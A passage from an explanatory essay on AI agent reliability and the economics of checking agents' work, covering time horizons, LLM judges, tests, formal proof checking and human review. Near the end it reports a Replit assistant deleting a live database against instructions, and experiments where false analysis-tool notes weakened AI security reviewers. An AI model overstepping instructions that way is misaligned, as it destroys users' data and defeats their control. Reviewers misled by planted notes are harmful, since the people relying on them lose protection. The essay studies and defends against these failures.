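$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

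METR's time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Extending the same curve would give about 4 minutes at 95% and 30 seconds at 99%. This extrapolation is rough, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Still, the estimates support Marcus's objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard doesn't address reliable performance.

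Later models have much longer time horizons. In May 2026, METR's chart showed Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate, the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure reliably, and 4 hours at an 80% success rate. Faisal puts the horizon of the latest models at about a working week.

The gap between the two horizons comes partly from the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes of that size would cut a 50% horizon of 16 hours to about 10 and raise an 80% horizon of 4 hours to about 8. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally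 hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A horizon doesn't measure consistency. GPT-5 got the same result on every attempt for about two thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon, which implies an outcome consistency of at least 0.67. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task could have the same horizon and a consistency of zero.

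Horizons on real work are far shorter than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using data the companies published about their own research. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Part of the difference comes from how METR measures human time. Its testers are skilled but know as little about each project as a new hire, and an employee who knows the project might do the same job several times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

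### When a check pays for itself

Whether a user can accept an error rate depends on what a mistake costs and on the chance of catching it. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong and each error that gets through costs $2,000. Accepting everything unchecked costs an average of $100 per output. Running a $30 check on each output that catches 80% of the errors reduces this to $50, which is $30 for the check plus an expected $20 loss from missed errors.

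In general, if $e$ is the error rate, $L$ the loss per missed error, $k$ the cost of the check and $d$ the share of errors it catches, the expected cost with the check is

$$k + e(1-d)L$$

The check is worthwhile if $edL > k$. The table shows the expected cost per output with the same 5% error rate and $30 check.

| Loss per missed error | No check | Check catches 80% | Check catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
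| $2,000 | $100 | $50 | $110 |
| $200 | $10 | $32 | $38 |

A check might catch only 20% of errors because it misses the same things the author missed, for example when a model reviews its code with the same misreading of the request. If a missed error costs $2,000, a $30 check has to catch more than 30% of errors to be worthwhile. If a missed error costs only $200, even the good check costs more than it saves.

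False alarms add to the cost. If the check also rejects 10% of correct outputs, and sorting out each false alarm takes $100 of somebody's time, the average cost rises by $9.50.

Good discrimination, meaning that an agent is less confident in its wrong outputs than in its correct ones, lets a user check only some of the outputs. For example, if 5% of outputs are wrong, each uncaught error costs $500, and a $30 check catches 80% of errors, then checking nothing costs an average of $25 per output and checking everything costs $35. If the fifth of outputs with the lowest confidence contains 60% of the errors, checking only those costs $19. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, checking a fifth costs $27, which is more than checking nothing.

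### What each kind of check can catch

Checks differ in the information they bring to the output and in the faults they can't detect.

| Check | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A second look, perhaps by another method | Misunderstandings that the model repeats |
| A second model | Different training, if it comes from elsewhere | Faults common to both models, and conflicts with material it hasn't received |
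| Tests | The results of running the code | Faults on untested inputs |
| Human review | Knowledge of what users need | Plausible details in long outputs |
| Proof checker | A check of every logical step | A formal statement that doesn't match the intention |

Self-review can be worth paying for even if it misses most errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found only about 27% of planted errors when it reviewed its work in a new session. That is just short of the 30% needed in the example to justify a $30 review. But if a review costs $2, catching 27% of the errors saves an average of $27. Someone also has to go through the problems it reports, most of which didn't match a planted error.

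Using a different model as the judge helps less if the judge lacks the relevant material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which an assistant wrote that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also received them, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

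Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it accepts, so random guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so a cheap judge with the source was much better than an expensive one without it.

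Acting on a badly informed judge's feedback can be worse than having no judge. In a test of following instructions, a system's answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After the system revised them using feedback from a judge that had seen neither the user's request nor the detailed requirements, they met 70%. Feedback from a judge that had seen only the request lowered the figure nearly as much. Simply telling the system to revise instead raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%.

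Two models may also fail on the same outputs. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual error rates underestimates how often both fail. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error that would cost $20,000, and two $30 checks each miss 20% of the errors. If the checks miss errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both, and the expected cost per output is $100, including the checks. If they miss the same errors, 20% get past both and the expected cost is $260, compared with $230 for one check alone.

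Tests add information that neither model had, and a team can reuse them, so a suite that costs $3,000 to write costs $3 per output if it checks 1,000 outputs. Its quality depends on its inputs and expected results, and tests written by the model that wrote the code are often weak. Human reviewers can catch faults that the tests never covered, as the maintainers in METR's study did, but reading every change takes time and reviewers disagree.

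### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

A proof checker can make a result reliable even if its author isn't. Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis states that, apart from a simple known set, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. This function is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers.

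Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof is far too long for a person to check. Alpöge acknowledges not fully understanding some of its methods, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). But the check doesn't depend on Alpöge's understanding or Claude's usual error rate, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. A proof that the kernel accepts therefore can't contain any wrong arguments Claude may have tried along the way.

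The kernel is software and could contain a bug, so mathematicians also ran several checkers written independently of it. One took just over three minutes and another took less than 28 minutes. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checks used an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

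A Lean file can pass all these checks without proving the Riemann hypothesis. It might prove a weaker statement, for example about only some of the zeros, or it might assume an unproved result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, looked for both problems. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the statement exactly matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Nobody could have adjusted that definition to suit this proof, because it already existed when Alpöge and Claude started work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

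People still had to judge whether the formal definition matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they only had to read a short statement and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines. Understanding the proof's ideas is a separate task, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out, and it matters to mathematicians who want to use those ideas elsewhere.

The same method works for programs, and Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software. But most software is hard to specify exactly, because users often don't know what they want until they see it running.

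### Work without an automatic check

Research proposals are among the hardest outputs to check, because nobody can run a test suite on a proposal and it may take years to find out whether the idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

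Random guessing would do as well as that model on 92 pairs about one time in 25, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so by luck is higher. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. People often disagree with the labels too, so the labels are an uncertain standard. Even so, a filter that uses these models' choices would discard many of the better proposals.

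Other judgement tasks give similar results. In a METR test reported by Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities. One of those two belongs to the same family as the model behind the year's most important computer-checked proof. Claude's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how far a user can trust its judgement where no checker exists.

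### How much to delegate

Rapid progress is a good reason to delegate more. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 13% of four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own in March and 35% in October. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A rule about which tasks to delegate can therefore become too cautious within months, at least for tasks like speeding up a script, where anyone can measure the result by timing it.

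Models can also repeat work cheaply, which makes a new kind of check possible. If two programs for the same task return different results on the same input, at least one must be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call the probability of such a disagreement incoherence, $I$, and prove that

$$I \le 2E$$

where $E$ is the probability that a program is wrong on a random input. Two programs can disagree only if one or the other is wrong, and each is wrong with probability $E$.

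In the earlier invented example, 70 versions of `second_largest` are faulty, 20 are repaired and 10 crash. On [5, 5, 3], two versions picked at random would disagree 46% of the time, so at least 23% of versions must be wrong. The true figure is 80%, but the user can detect a problem without knowing the right answer. In tests on 16 models, comparing ten programs per task detected about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms. Using 50 programs raised that share by eight percentage points. The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. It also assumes that each input has only one right output, so it could raise a false alarm on [5, 5] if two versions handle the missing answer in different but reasonable ways.

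On harder work, repeated attempts help only up to a point. METR compared how much AI agents and people would have to spend to achieve the same speedup in training a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents were cheaper only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the agent's model. Careful rechecking also showed that apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

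An agent's error rate should be compared with that of the person who would otherwise do the work, because people fail too. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR's human testers sometimes gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time. METR, however, bases a task's length on the successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

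Agents with equal error rates can still differ in risk if one agent's rare failures are much worse. In the τ-bench tests, most rule violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common kind was wrong charges and refunds. But Rabanser and colleagues also cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If one output in 1,000 destroys data worth $500,000, this adds $500 to the average cost per output, five times as much as the ordinary errors in the earlier example. A trial of 1,000 outputs would have about a 37% chance of containing no such failure.

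Reviewing finished work can't prevent this kind of loss, because the agent does the damage while it works. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted account and enforcing the limits with separate controls that it can't override. The protection needed also depends on whether a person approves the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

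Human review provides less protection if fluent output discourages careful checking. Deloitte Australia, for instance, prepared a report for the government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, both apparently written by AI. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews earlier research on how people follow wrong advice from automated aids and overlook problems that the aids don't flag. Explanations can make this worse, although they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task. Much of this research concerns settings such as medical decisions, so the size of the effect in code review is uncertain.

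Liu and Gao found a similar weakness in AI reviewers in their own experiments. They asked models to check C and C++ functions for security faults and supplied notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. When a note falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, the models' detection rate for real faults was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False warnings that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models usually looked for the check and found it.

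Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When the notes contained false reassurance, having one model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were false, raised its accuracy by 12 points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Similarly, earlier research supports having human reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the AI's.
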